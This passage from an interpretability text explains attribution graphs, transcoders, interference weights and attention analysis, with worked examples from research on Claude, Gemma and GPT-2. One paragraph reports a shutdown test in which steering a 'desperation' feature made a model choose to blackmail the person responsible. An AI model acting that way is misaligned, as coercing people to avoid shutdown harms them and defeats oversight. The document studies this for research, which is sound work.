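The researchers tested these paths by changing features in the original model. This is awkward with cross-layer features because they write to many layers. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3, and part of layer 3's output in the original model is a response to layer 2's output. Subtracting the feature's contribution at layer 2 then already lowers layer 3's output, so subtracting its contribution at layer 3 as well counts part of its effect twice.

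Constrained patching avoids this double counting. The researchers choose a range of layers, calculate what each MLP output in the range would be if the feature had a different activation, and hold the outputs at those values. They then let the later MLP layers respond normally, with attention patterns still fixed. An alternative called iterative patching also recalculates the features inside the range. It captures more of the feature's effect, but errors build up with each recalculation.

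In the acronym experiments, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed a group of features by setting each one to the opposite of its original value. Suppressing "Group", "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for that word's letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened "say DA_", as we would expect if that group combines the two letters.

Reversing the sign of "say _A" or "say DA_" had only a minor effect on the score for "DAG", but setting "say _A" to −5 times its original value had a larger effect. The researchers point out that the "say _A" group contains one feature, while "say D_" contains six, and that "say _A" influences the answer through "say DA_".

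According to the graph, the "Analytics" features affect the answer mostly through "say" features in layer 13 and beyond. The effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features should therefore level off when the patched range ends just before layer 13. It should shrink as the range extends further, because patching fixes the MLP outputs in the layers it covers, and the "say" features there can no longer pass on the change.

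These results support the graph, but some of the tests were easy to pass. If a target feature lies within the patched range, its response to a direct edge must match the graph because both come from the same linear calculation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) calls such confirmations trivial and treats changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. Suppressing "Digital" changes "DAG" only if the later steps work in the original model too.

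The experimenters also chose, for each group, the range of layers that reduced the answer's score the most. They set features to negative values because setting them to zero often has too little effect, which suggests that the features capture only part of the mechanism. However, Lindsey and colleagues state that in their case studies they chose the labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

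Large changes can also push other features across their activation thresholds, but the graph's edges are calculated on the assumption that the same features stay active. In the toy network of *One Nonlinearity Left*, suppressing one feature in layer 1 switched roughly 20 of the 96 features in each later layer on or off. The graph predicted the changes almost perfectly one layer later, but much less well after six. The toy network was made of cross-layer features, so the poor predictions came from the assumption that the same features stay active, not from a badly trained transcoder.

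### Per-layer or cross-layer transcoders

The same procedure works with an ordinary transcoder for each layer, which is easier to train. The main difference is that the paths are longer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where the correct answer is "Denmark", the average path from the prompt to the output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder. Both had 10 million features.

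One path in the per-layer graph was a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph replaced them with features in layer 1. Such chains may be necessary because the residual stream grows as it passes through the layers, so information from an early layer fades unless later layers amplify it. A single cross-layer feature can do all of this amplification. It also makes tracing more reliable, because a path in a per-layer graph breaks if the dictionary lacks a feature for even one step.

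Shorter paths are easier to read, but they can be less accurate. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if it also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that the training encourages this kind of error. In a toy model that computes logical functions in several steps, cross-layer transcoders could replace the sequence with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same answers. This is because the sparsity loss penalizes every active intermediate feature, and a cross-layer transcoder can avoid this penalty by having an early feature write the results of the later steps directly.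 A per-layer transcoder can't do this, because its features write to only one layer.

There is still a good case for cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that they did at least as well as per-layer ones for the same amount of training compute. In an August 2025 review of work on attribution graphs, written by researchers from five organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared the two types on GPT-2. Cross-layer transcoders generally left less of the graph's influence to error nodes, even with roughly equal numbers of parameters, though the per-layer versions were not dramatically worse. If a claim depends on the number or order of steps, it makes sense to check it with both types of transcoder.

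### An open-source library and independent replications

Anthropic's graphs described models that outside researchers couldn't inspect. In *circuit-tracer* (2025), Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues present an open-source library that applies the method to public models. A user supplies a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt. The library calculates the edges, prunes the graph and displays it in a browser, where the user can label features, group them and change their activations.

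Hanna and colleagues report that *circuit-tracer* works on models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source tools. By version 0.5.0, it also supported Gemma-3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, using per-layer transcoders. Small models run on a free cloud service. The website Neuronpedia lets people generate graphs without writing code, and by August 2025 its users had made more than 7,000 of them. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a separate library for training cross-layer transcoders, which remains the step that takes the most compute.

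Hanna and colleagues used their library to repeat a result from Claude 3.5 Haiku on Gemma-2-2B. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its graph contained a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin", along with paths from Dallas to Austin that bypassed them. The researchers set the Texas features to −4 times their values and added California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, at 10 times their original strength. The top answer changed from Austin (44% probability) to Sacramento (30%). This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state, but such large changes are weak evidence of how strongly it normally relies on that representation.

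Arora and colleagues repeated one of Anthropic's case studies using ordinary neurons as nodes and got similar results, which makes it less likely that the mechanism was an artefact of the transcoder.

A more demanding check is to apply the method to a behaviour that researchers already understand. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small. The resulting replacement model matched the original's top token 59% of the time. They then drew a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the same kind of prompt that Conmy and colleagues used to test ACDC. Earlier work had found neurons in GPT-2 that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of years before it.

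The graph led to features that were relevant to the task but worked somewhat differently. One of the most influential favoured large numbers, especially those above 60, whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790, where 62 is wrong. Another was active only when the starting year's last two digits were between 06 and 14, and it promoted numbers from about 10 to 30. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

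Dunefsky and colleagues had already studied the same task with an ordinary transcoder for a single MLP layer. A handful of its features reproduced most of the model's performance, and sets of up to about 20 features did better than equal numbers of neurons. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, apparently because that feature raised the scores of all years about equally. Both studies found some useful features and some that were unhelpful or hard to explain.

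The differences from the known neurons may come partly from how Goodfire selected the features. They came from the graph for 1711, which would favour features that suit a starting year near 11. A graph for 1760 might contain others. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also attribute the narrow features to the sparsity training, which rewards features that are active on few inputs. They compare attribution graphs to execution traces, which are records of what a program did on one run. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

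## Extending a graph from one prompt to all prompts

Addition is the task where researchers have come closest to a graph that holds for every input. There are only 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99, so a researcher can run a model on all of them and record exactly when each feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which gets all 10,000 right. They started with an attribution graph for a single sum and then looked for the same structure in the weights.

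### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In the graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the model works out the rough size of the answer and its last digit separately. On one path, features for the approximate size of each number lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for sums ending in 5. The paths meet at features for 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

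Ameisen and colleagues call the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" a lookup table feature, because it works like one entry in a memorized addition table. They first mistook one such feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature, because numbers ending in 5 tended to follow it in the text. They plotted each feature's activation at the "=" sign for all 10,000 sums on a 100 × 100 grid to see what it responded to. For two-digit addition, this plot describes the feature completely. A feature for one total appears as a diagonal line, and a feature for particular last digits appears as regular stripes or dots.

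The researchers tested the graph by suppressing groups of features, as in the acronym experiments. Suppressing the last-digit features for either number weakened the lookup feature and the features for sums ending in 5, but left the "near 92" features mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-magnitude features did the reverse. These results are good evidence that the two paths are separate.

The graph predicted which digit would go wrong, but not what would replace it. When the researchers suppressed "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added the 9 to itself. By that logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91.

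### Why the model needs a lookup step

A feature for every pair of numbers that adds up to 5 might seem simpler than a set of lookup features. But no feature can do this in one step from separate information about the two numbers. Its preactivation P would be a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, plus a constant. It follows that

P(1, 4) + P(2, 3) = P(1, 3) + P(2, 4)

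because both sides contain the same contributions. Suppose the feature is active whenever P is above zero. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't add up to 5.

A lookup feature avoids this problem by responding to only one combination. If "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" each contribute 1 and the constant is −1.5, the preactivation is 0.5 when both are present and −0.5 when only one is. A later feature can add up the outputs of the lookup features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and every other combination whose sum ends in 5. The original model's neurons have the same limitation, so the model probably needs an intermediate step too, though not necessarily these features.

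Researchers have also described arithmetic in terms of circles. According to Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. It represents these numbers with features that trace circles in activation space. Ameisen and colleagues interpret their features as high- and low-precision versions of a similar method. They acknowledge that a transcoder may not divide the calculation in the simplest way. But some important features in their graphs, such as one for numbers starting with 95, don't fit the circular description.

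### From one sum to all 10,000

To describe addition in general, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the edges for one prompt with virtual weights, which are the same for every sum. They used only the direct route along the residual stream at a single token, because the routes through attention heads change with the prompt. This route still includes much of the calculation, because the lookup and sum features are all active at the "=" sign, after attention heads have brought information about both numbers there.

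The researchers kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems. In their smaller 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent on addition. These form about 4.3 million pairs, compared with about 50 trillion pairs in that model's full transcoder.

The restriction also removes many misleading edges. A feature for Polish surnames might have a large virtual weight to the "sum ends in 5" feature, but if it is never active on an addition problem, that weight can't affect the answers. With such features gone, most of the remaining edges made sense given the plots of the two features they connected.

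The resulting graph generalizes the one for 36 + 59. Features for particular numbers feed lookup features, which feed sum features. Many of these features also affect the output directly. For example, the lookup feature for 6 + 9 raises the scores of all numbers ending in 5. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the very last layers. Nikankin and colleagues earlier described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". Ameisen and colleagues call their version a graph of heuristics, because the simpler heuristics feed the more precise ones.

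### Why the whole network is harder to read

Virtual weights are much less informative without the restriction to one task. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. They attribute this to interference weights.

Olah and colleagues explain how such weights arise, using a network that only has to copy each feature to itself. With enough dimensions, every feature would have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to the others. But if five features share two dimensions, with directions of length 1 spaced 72° apart, each feature has a weight of 0.31 to each of its two neighbours and −0.81 to each of the other two. None of these 20 connections between different features helps with copying, yet even a perfect feature dictionary would show them.

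The same note considers two definitions of interference. The first compares each weight with the one the network would have if it had room for every feature. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it doesn't worsen the network's loss (its prediction error). Both definitions take too much computation to apply to a large model, since the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features.

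Ameisen and colleagues looked for signs of interference in the 18-layer model by checking the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among the top one-millionth of positive weights by size, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in this sample. This suggests interference, though some of these weights may matter in other text.

Another problem is that the direct virtual weights leave out attention heads, through which many features affect each other. A researcher could calculate a weight for every possible head, but would still need to know which tokens each head attends to and when. Those weights would also miss signals that pass through several heads in succession.

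### Weighting connections by how often they are used

One way to filter out interference is to multiply each virtual weight, V, by a measure of how much the model uses it. Expected residual attribution (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues also calculated, is a source feature's average direct contribution to a target, counting only tokens on which the target is active:

ERA = V × average of (source activation if the target is active, otherwise 0)

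Ameisen and colleagues also introduced a target-weighted version, called TWERA. It gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active, because weak activations often have several unrelated meanings:

TWERA = V × average of (source activation × target activation) / average target activation

If every activation is either 0 or 1, TWERA is the virtual weight multiplied by the share of the target's activations on which the source is also active.

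| Virtual weight | Target's activations shared with the source | TWERA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 of 10 | 0.4 |
| 2 | none | 0 |
| −3 | none, because the source suppresses the target | 0 |

For the first pair, ERA would also depend on how rare the target is. It would be 0.04 if the target's 10 activations occurred among 100 tokens, and 0.004 if they occurred among 1,000. Dividing by the target's average activation removes this effect.

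TWERA correctly discards the weight of 2, but it also discards the weight of −3, which keeps the target off. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to suppress the source and see whether the target becomes active.

TWERA made the game feature's connections much easier to interpret. It kept the links to another game-name feature and an ultimate frisbee feature, and removed links to many unrelated concepts. The researchers also used global weights to find that features for specific kinds of harm feed into a general "harmful requests" feature.

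However, TWERA can also make a tiny weight look important. If the virtual weight is 0.01 and the source activates at 50 whenever the target is active, TWERA is 0.5, higher than the value for the first pair in the table. Ameisen and colleagues found many such cases. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that TWERA therefore depends on the dataset and is less reliable as a weight-based method.

I think this objection is fair, because a TWERA graph calculated from legal contracts could look quite different from one calculated from Python code, even though the model's weights are the same. TWERA is a compromise between a graph of weights and a graph of co-activation. Its advantage over co-activation alone is that it never adds an edge between two features that have no direct weight between them.

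### Predicting which features steer the model

TWERA can still help researchers work out what a feature does. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner used it to predict which features would change a model's answer when steered (artificially made more or less active).

In one prompt, they asked the model for the colour of grass. Two features in the middle layers looked almost the same by the usual measures, since both were active on similar text about green and promoted similar words. But suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other did nothing.

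The feature that changed the answer was connected downstream to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other was connected mostly to features for hexadecimal colour codes, which web pages use to specify colours. The researchers therefore asked the model for the hex value of green. Suppressing the second feature now changed the answer from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue.

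They then collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to change the answer. In the table, 0 means the correct feature always came first and 1 means it always came last. Random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average rank of the correct feature |
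|---|---|
| Text that activates it | 0.457 |
| Activating text and words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Downstream features helped more than the list of promoted words, but the predictions were still often wrong. The test was small, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The researchers tried the same approach on a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and can blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognizes this as a test and refuses. Several features were related to desperation, and their connections helped identify the one that mattered for safety, which its label could not do. Only that feature had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features for discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the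 model choose blackmail, and strengthening any of the others did not.

### Measuring interference in a one-layer transformer

TWERA treats a frequently used connection as important, but it doesn't measure whether that connection improves the model's predictions. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured this directly in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They used a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and about 2.9 million parameters, and replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features, plus an error term to keep the output exact.

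They then wrote out all the virtual weights in the model. These weights connect tokens and their positions to features and output logits, both directly and through attention heads. They also connect features to logits and determine where the heads attend. There were 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model.

For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make the predictions worse. Tokens and logits have obvious meanings, so a badly chosen feature can't explain this interference.

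Turner and colleagues scored weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, it is

effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of [s² × p × (1 − p)]

where s is the source's activation and p is the probability of the output token. Suppose the source is active on 1% of tokens, always with s = 1. A weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.00001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0000002. A weight of only 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.3 scores about 0.00026, which is roughly 1,300 times as high. A large weight therefore has little effect if it promotes a token that the rest of the model makes very unlikely.

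Helpfulness is the average change in the model's loss when the researchers remove a weight. It is positive if the predictions get worse without the weight. For weights that lead directly to an output token, the formula is

helpfulness = average of [log(1 − p × (1 − e^(−sw))) + (sw if this token is correct, otherwise 0)]

The logarithm is negative whenever the weight raises the token's score, and it represents the penalty for taking probability away from other tokens. The second part is the benefit when the token is correct. Since "utions" is never correct after "IN", its weight brings only the penalty.

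Measuring helpfulness takes a lot of data, because most weights improve some predictions and worsen others. The researchers could calculate effectiveness for all 331 million weights using about 537 million tokens of text. But for helpfulness, they estimated the overall pattern from random samples of the weights, using 1 billion tokens.

### What the scores found

The size of a virtual weight did not reliably show whether it was helpful. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text were helpful and promoted parts of Chinese characters. But the largest weights of a feature for word endings in French and other European languages promoted Arabic script. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down the list, though some harmful weights remained among the helpful ones near the top.

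For the token "IN", sorting by effectiveness removed "utions" from the top and put "E" in second place, behind "T". The other top continuations were also in capital letters, as we would expect after "IN".

The scores also helped explain a feature that is strongly active only on line breaks, mostly in blocks of computer code. Its largest positive inputs came from positions in the text, but these were misleading because position also affected the feature through attention, which nearly cancelled the effect. The most effective inputs included other whitespace tokens, which had negative weights. Attention gives the feature similar input on line breaks and other whitespace, and the negative weights mostly stop it from activating on the other whitespace.

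TWERA would miss such a weight if the weight kept the feature off completely. Effectiveness can detect it, because for weights into a feature, the researchers compare the feature's activation with and without the weight. Suppose a target feature has a constant input of 1 and receives −3 from an active source. The target is off, but its activation would be 1 without that weight, so the weight counts as effective.

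In a sample of 1,111 weights, the least effective had almost no influence on the loss. The moderately effective ones included both helpful and harmful weights, and the most effective were all helpful. In each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight scored at least 10 times as high as any harmful one.

### How many weights can be removed

Turner and colleagues then removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The loss is in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats per token, compared with 8.32 for assigning every token equal probability.

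| Weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | about 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | about 99 million | 0.01 nats |
| 85% | about 50 million | 0.07 nats |

Removing the weights with the lowest effectiveness worked far better than removing the smallest ones, but the graph was still very large for such a small model. Keeping only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, made the predictions much worse.

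A better score probably wouldn't solve this problem. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, although many had very small effects. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.43% of weights provide 90% of the total benefit, and the most helpful 13.6% provide 99%. Even 2.43% is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the model's original number of parameters. These estimates come from removing weights one at a time, so removing many together could have a different effect.

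The researchers suspect that the model needs different nodes. If tokens were grouped by language or part of speech, for example, one connection might replace thousands between individual words. Their results suggest that removing interference, which they had hoped would reveal a small, readable graph, is only part of the solution.

It is unclear how well these numbers apply to large models, because the transformer had only one layer, its loss was still falling when training stopped, and some of its transcoder features had several meanings. Neither score is practical to compute for all the weights of a frontier model. Turner and colleagues found that a modified version of expected attribution gave similar results to effectiveness, so measures that need less compute, like ERA and TWERA, may remain useful despite their flaws.

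Removing interference weights also limits what a graph can predict. Olah and colleagues note that these weights are real connections and may be one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. A graph without them could describe the model's normal behaviour well but still miss the connections that an attacker exploits.

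## Attention patterns as part of the graph

An attribution graph reuses the original model's attention patterns, so it doesn't explain why the attention heads attended where they did. For some prompts, this is most of what we want to understand.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives two examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph has a strong direct edge to the output from "Sally" features on the earlier "Sally". This edge shows that the model copied the name, but the graph doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than "visiting" or "sad".

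The second prompt asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers B, and the graph has an edge from "B" features on the token "B" to the output. If the model had wrongly answered C, the graph could have looked much the same, with C in place of B. The graph includes the result of the model's choice but doesn't show how the model chose between the three options, which is the step that matters.

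Each edge also sums the signals passing through every possible attention head, so the graph doesn't show which heads carried them. Kamath and colleagues worked on both problems.

### Splitting an attention score into feature pairs

An attention head computes a query vector from the attending token and a key vector from each token it can attend to. The dot product of a query and a key is an attention score. The softmax function then turns the scores for these tokens into weights that add up to 1.

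Let x be the residual stream at the attending token and y the residual stream at the other token. The head's query and key matrices are W_Q and W_K. Suppose sparse autoencoders rewrite x as a sum of features with activations aᵢ and directions uᵢ, and y as a sum of features with activations bⱼ and directions vⱼ. Then

score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y)

score ≈ sum over all i and j of aᵢ × bⱼ × [(W_Q uᵢ) · (W_K vⱼ)]

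Each term belongs to one pair of features, one on each token. Kamath and colleagues call the terms query-key (QK) attributions. Adding the terms that involve constants and reconstruction errors makes the sum exact. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) separates the activations from the factor in square brackets, which depends only on the weights. That factor plays the same role for attention scores as a virtual weight does for ordinary edges.

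*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) split attention scores into feature pairs in Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. Kamath and colleagues later applied the same basic idea to a commercial model and connected the results to attribution graphs.

One of their prompts repeats the name "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". The table shows how the score between the second "Mary" and the earlier "Sue" might break down. The numbers are invented, but the pattern matches what the researchers found.

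| Query feature on "Mary" | Key feature on "Sue": token after "Mary" (activation 3) | Key feature on "Sue": name of an aunt or uncle (activation 2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (activation 2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle (activation 1) | 1 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |

Almost all of the total score of 5.2 comes from two independent matches. One would work for any repeated "Mary", and the other for any aunt or uncle. Removing the "Mary" feature from the query would lower the score to 2, so the head might still attend somewhat to "Sue".

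How much attention "Sue" gets also depends on the other tokens' scores. If the only alternative has a score of 2, "Sue" gets 96% of the attention before the "Mary" feature is removed and 50% after. If the alternative has a score of 7, "Sue" gets only 14% even with both matches. QK attributions therefore explain the scores but don't directly explain the attention pattern. To find out why a head ignored a token, a researcher has to look through that token's scores as well, and Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to pick out the important negative terms.

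The number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of active features. If 200 features are active on each token, a single head has 40,000 feature pairs for one pair of tokens. In a prompt of 50 tokens, attention is possible between 1,275 pairs of tokens, so each head has 51 million feature pairs. Errors also compound. If the features captured 80% of the relevant signal on both the query and key sides, feature pairs would account for only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the score, and the rest would involve an error term.

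Kamath and colleagues keep this manageable by sorting the terms by size and examining only the heads that carry an edge they care about. Adding up each row of the table also gives each query feature's total contribution, which is 3.2 for "Mary" and 2 for the aunt-or-uncle feature.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

Working out which heads carried an edge in a transcoder graph is hard because a signal can pass through several heads. In each layer, it can go through any one head or skip them all. In a model with 12 heads per layer, like GPT-2 small, a signal that crosses five layers has 13⁵ (about 371,000) possible routes, before counting the tokens it could pass through.

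Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features from a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. A signal can then pass through at most one head per edge, and each head's share of the edge, called its head loading, is

(source activation) × (target activation) × (match between what the head writes and the target's direction) × (attention between the two tokens)

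Unlike transcoders, autoencoders don't make the edges through MLP layers linear, so the new graphs are less reliable for MLP computation and may apply only to the prompt being studied. The researchers also tried two designs that use learned features for the attention layers, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

### What the feature pairs revealed

In the Aunt Sally prompt, the model copies "Sally" in two steps. On the first "Sally", heads attend to "Aunt" and record that the previous token was "Aunt". Their attention scores come mostly from "first name" features in the query and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." in the key. On the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" by combining a general search for names with a more specific search for names of aunts and uncles.

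To test the second step, the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature on "Sally" only where it entered the heads' attention scores, so the heads could still copy the same information if they attended to it. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. This is strong evidence that the feature helps predict the name by directing attention. But the analysis did not account for position, which would matter if the text mentioned two aunts and the model had to choose the more recent one.

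The multiple-choice heads work similarly. The key features respond to correct answers, and the main query feature responds when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The constant part of the query also favours correct answers, so the heads tend to attend to them even when nobody has asked a question. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on answer B and strengthened them on A or C, and the changes in the model's answer supported this account.

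The method also explained a result that the earlier graphs had not. In French, the model correctly gives "grand" (big) as the opposite of "petit" (small), and the original graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large". The new analysis traced those edges to a limited set of attention heads. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features in the query, the model began to predict words close in meaning to "petit", such as "faible" (weak).

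Sometimes which attention heads are involved explains a model's answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers expected the model to work out a banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. In both cases, features on "banana" fed into the features that produced the answer, and those inputs didn't explain why the answers differed.

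"Concordance heads" attend from the colour to the banana when the two match, and "discordance heads" do so when they don't. Yellow with banana raises the concordance heads' attention scores and lowers those of the discordance heads, while red with banana does the opposite. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of one such head could also change the answer. The same heads also distinguished correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones.

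### Why one job may need several heads

An attention head can have more than one function, and several heads can share a function. The likely reason, as with neurons, is that a model may learn more attention behaviours than it has heads and store them in superposition. A QK attribution for one head may then show only part of a behaviour, mixed with parts of others.

Kamath and colleagues had to change roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get the effect in the Aunt Sally prompt. When they held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. So the larger number probably includes some heads that matter only when others fail.

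In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested the idea more directly by training features that carry information between tokens. Each feature could use a mixture of attention heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the model usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features became harder to interpret.

They also found sharing between layers. An autoencoder trained jointly on the value vectors (the information that heads copy) from layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders to reach the same error. The best unit for a graph may therefore be neither a head nor a layer.

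### How stated harm changes a multiple-choice answer

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic used QK attributions to study a behaviour that matters for safety. They wrote 129 questions with two answer options each and paired every question with a statement that the user intended to use the answer to do harm. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all the questions correctly without these statements, but only 48.1% with them.

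Random guessing would score about 50%. So the model wasn't reliably choosing the wrong answer, as it might if it had a consistent strategy of misleading the user. The researchers considered three explanations.

1. **The model no longer recognizes the right answer.** This was mostly false. The "correct answer" feature was weaker overall, but in about 93% of cases it was still more active on the right answer than on the wrong one.
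2. **The heads select the right answer, and a later step reverses it.** This was false too. The heads that normally attend to the right answer often attended to the wrong one.
3. **Refusal features interfere with those heads.** The evidence supported this explanation.

The interference came mainly from one query feature, "refuse and redirect", which is active when the model detects a harmful request and offers an alternative. This feature lowered the scores of tokens with active "harm detection" features. The researchers had expected it to act against the "correct answer" features in the key, but found no significant interaction between them.

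The normal pair of features still raised the right answer's score. For example, if it adds 3 to the right answer and 1 to the wrong one, while the harm pair subtracts 2.5 and 0.4, the scores are 0.5 and 0.6. The wrong answer is then slightly ahead, even though the model's signal for correctness is still stronger for the right one.

The researchers compared the interaction with 1,000 random feature pairs in one of the heads and found it was 3.4 standard deviations below the average. This alone is not very convincing, because a head can have tens of thousands of active pairs on a prompt, and some would be that extreme by chance.

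The interventions are better evidence. Suppressing "refuse and redirect" raised accuracy on the same questions from 48.1% to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, so the feature must affect the answers mainly through attention. The heads' attention also moved back towards the right answers.

The key side of the mechanism is less certain. Suppressing the "harm detection" feature on the right answer did not consistently restore accuracy, but strengthening it on the wrong answer, which made the model represent that option as more harmful, raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that the model may spread its assessment of harm over many features and layers. They also found that error terms interacted with "refuse and redirect" in ways they hadn't worked out, so the dictionary may be missing some of the relevant information.

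The base model, which had not yet been trained to be an assistant, answered every question correctly despite the harmful statements. Assistant training therefore produced the behaviour, but it may have reused an existing mechanism.

### Replacing attention with learned features

QK attributions break down the scores of the model's existing heads. A more ambitious approach is to replace the heads with a larger set of simpler units, as transcoders do for MLP layers.

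Jermyn and colleagues first trained an attention layer with many simple heads to imitate one of the model's own layers. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but the training was hard to get right and the results were messy. Their multi-token transcoders, whose features carry information between tokens, worked better. But these reuse the original heads' attention patterns, so they can't explain how the patterns arise.

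Their next method, QK diagonalization, learned a set of query features and a set of key features and let each query feature interact with only one key feature. This removes the quadratic growth, since 1,000 features on each side form 1,000 pairs instead of a million. But with the simplest kind of feature, the researchers struggled to get the normalized error in the attention patterns down to about 0.25 while keeping few features active. Around 1,000 features for repeating earlier text accounted for nearly all of the method's performance, and adding more features didn't improve it. Many of the 1,000 were easy to interpret, such as one for repeating surnames. Jermyn and colleagues suspected that a reasonable number of these simple pairs might not be enough to reproduce real attention.

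*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) introduces Lorsa, a method that replaces the attention layers of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B with thousands of small heads, only a few of which are active on each token. In Pythia, about 6,000 heads per layer replace the original 12, with 64 active at a time. Each new head writes in a single direction, so it has one activation, like a feature.

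About 25% of these units were spread over several original heads. One that repeats the word "you" was split almost equally between two heads in layer 5 of Pythia. In Llama, three units identified the first number in "36+62=". One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and the third to last digits from 6 to 8, so only 36 fits all three.

Lorsa units were about as interpretable as autoencoder features of the same layers. In 24 automatic comparisons, they scored higher in six and lower in three, with no clear difference in the rest. But He and colleagues simplified only what each head copies. Also simplifying the query and key parts made performance drop significantly, so they kept these parts at their original size and shared them among groups of heads. We therefore still need feature pairs to explain why a Lorsa unit attends to a particular token. Neuronpedia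 now offers graphs of Qwen3-1.7B that include Lorsa units as nodes and list the query and key features that contribute most to each unit.

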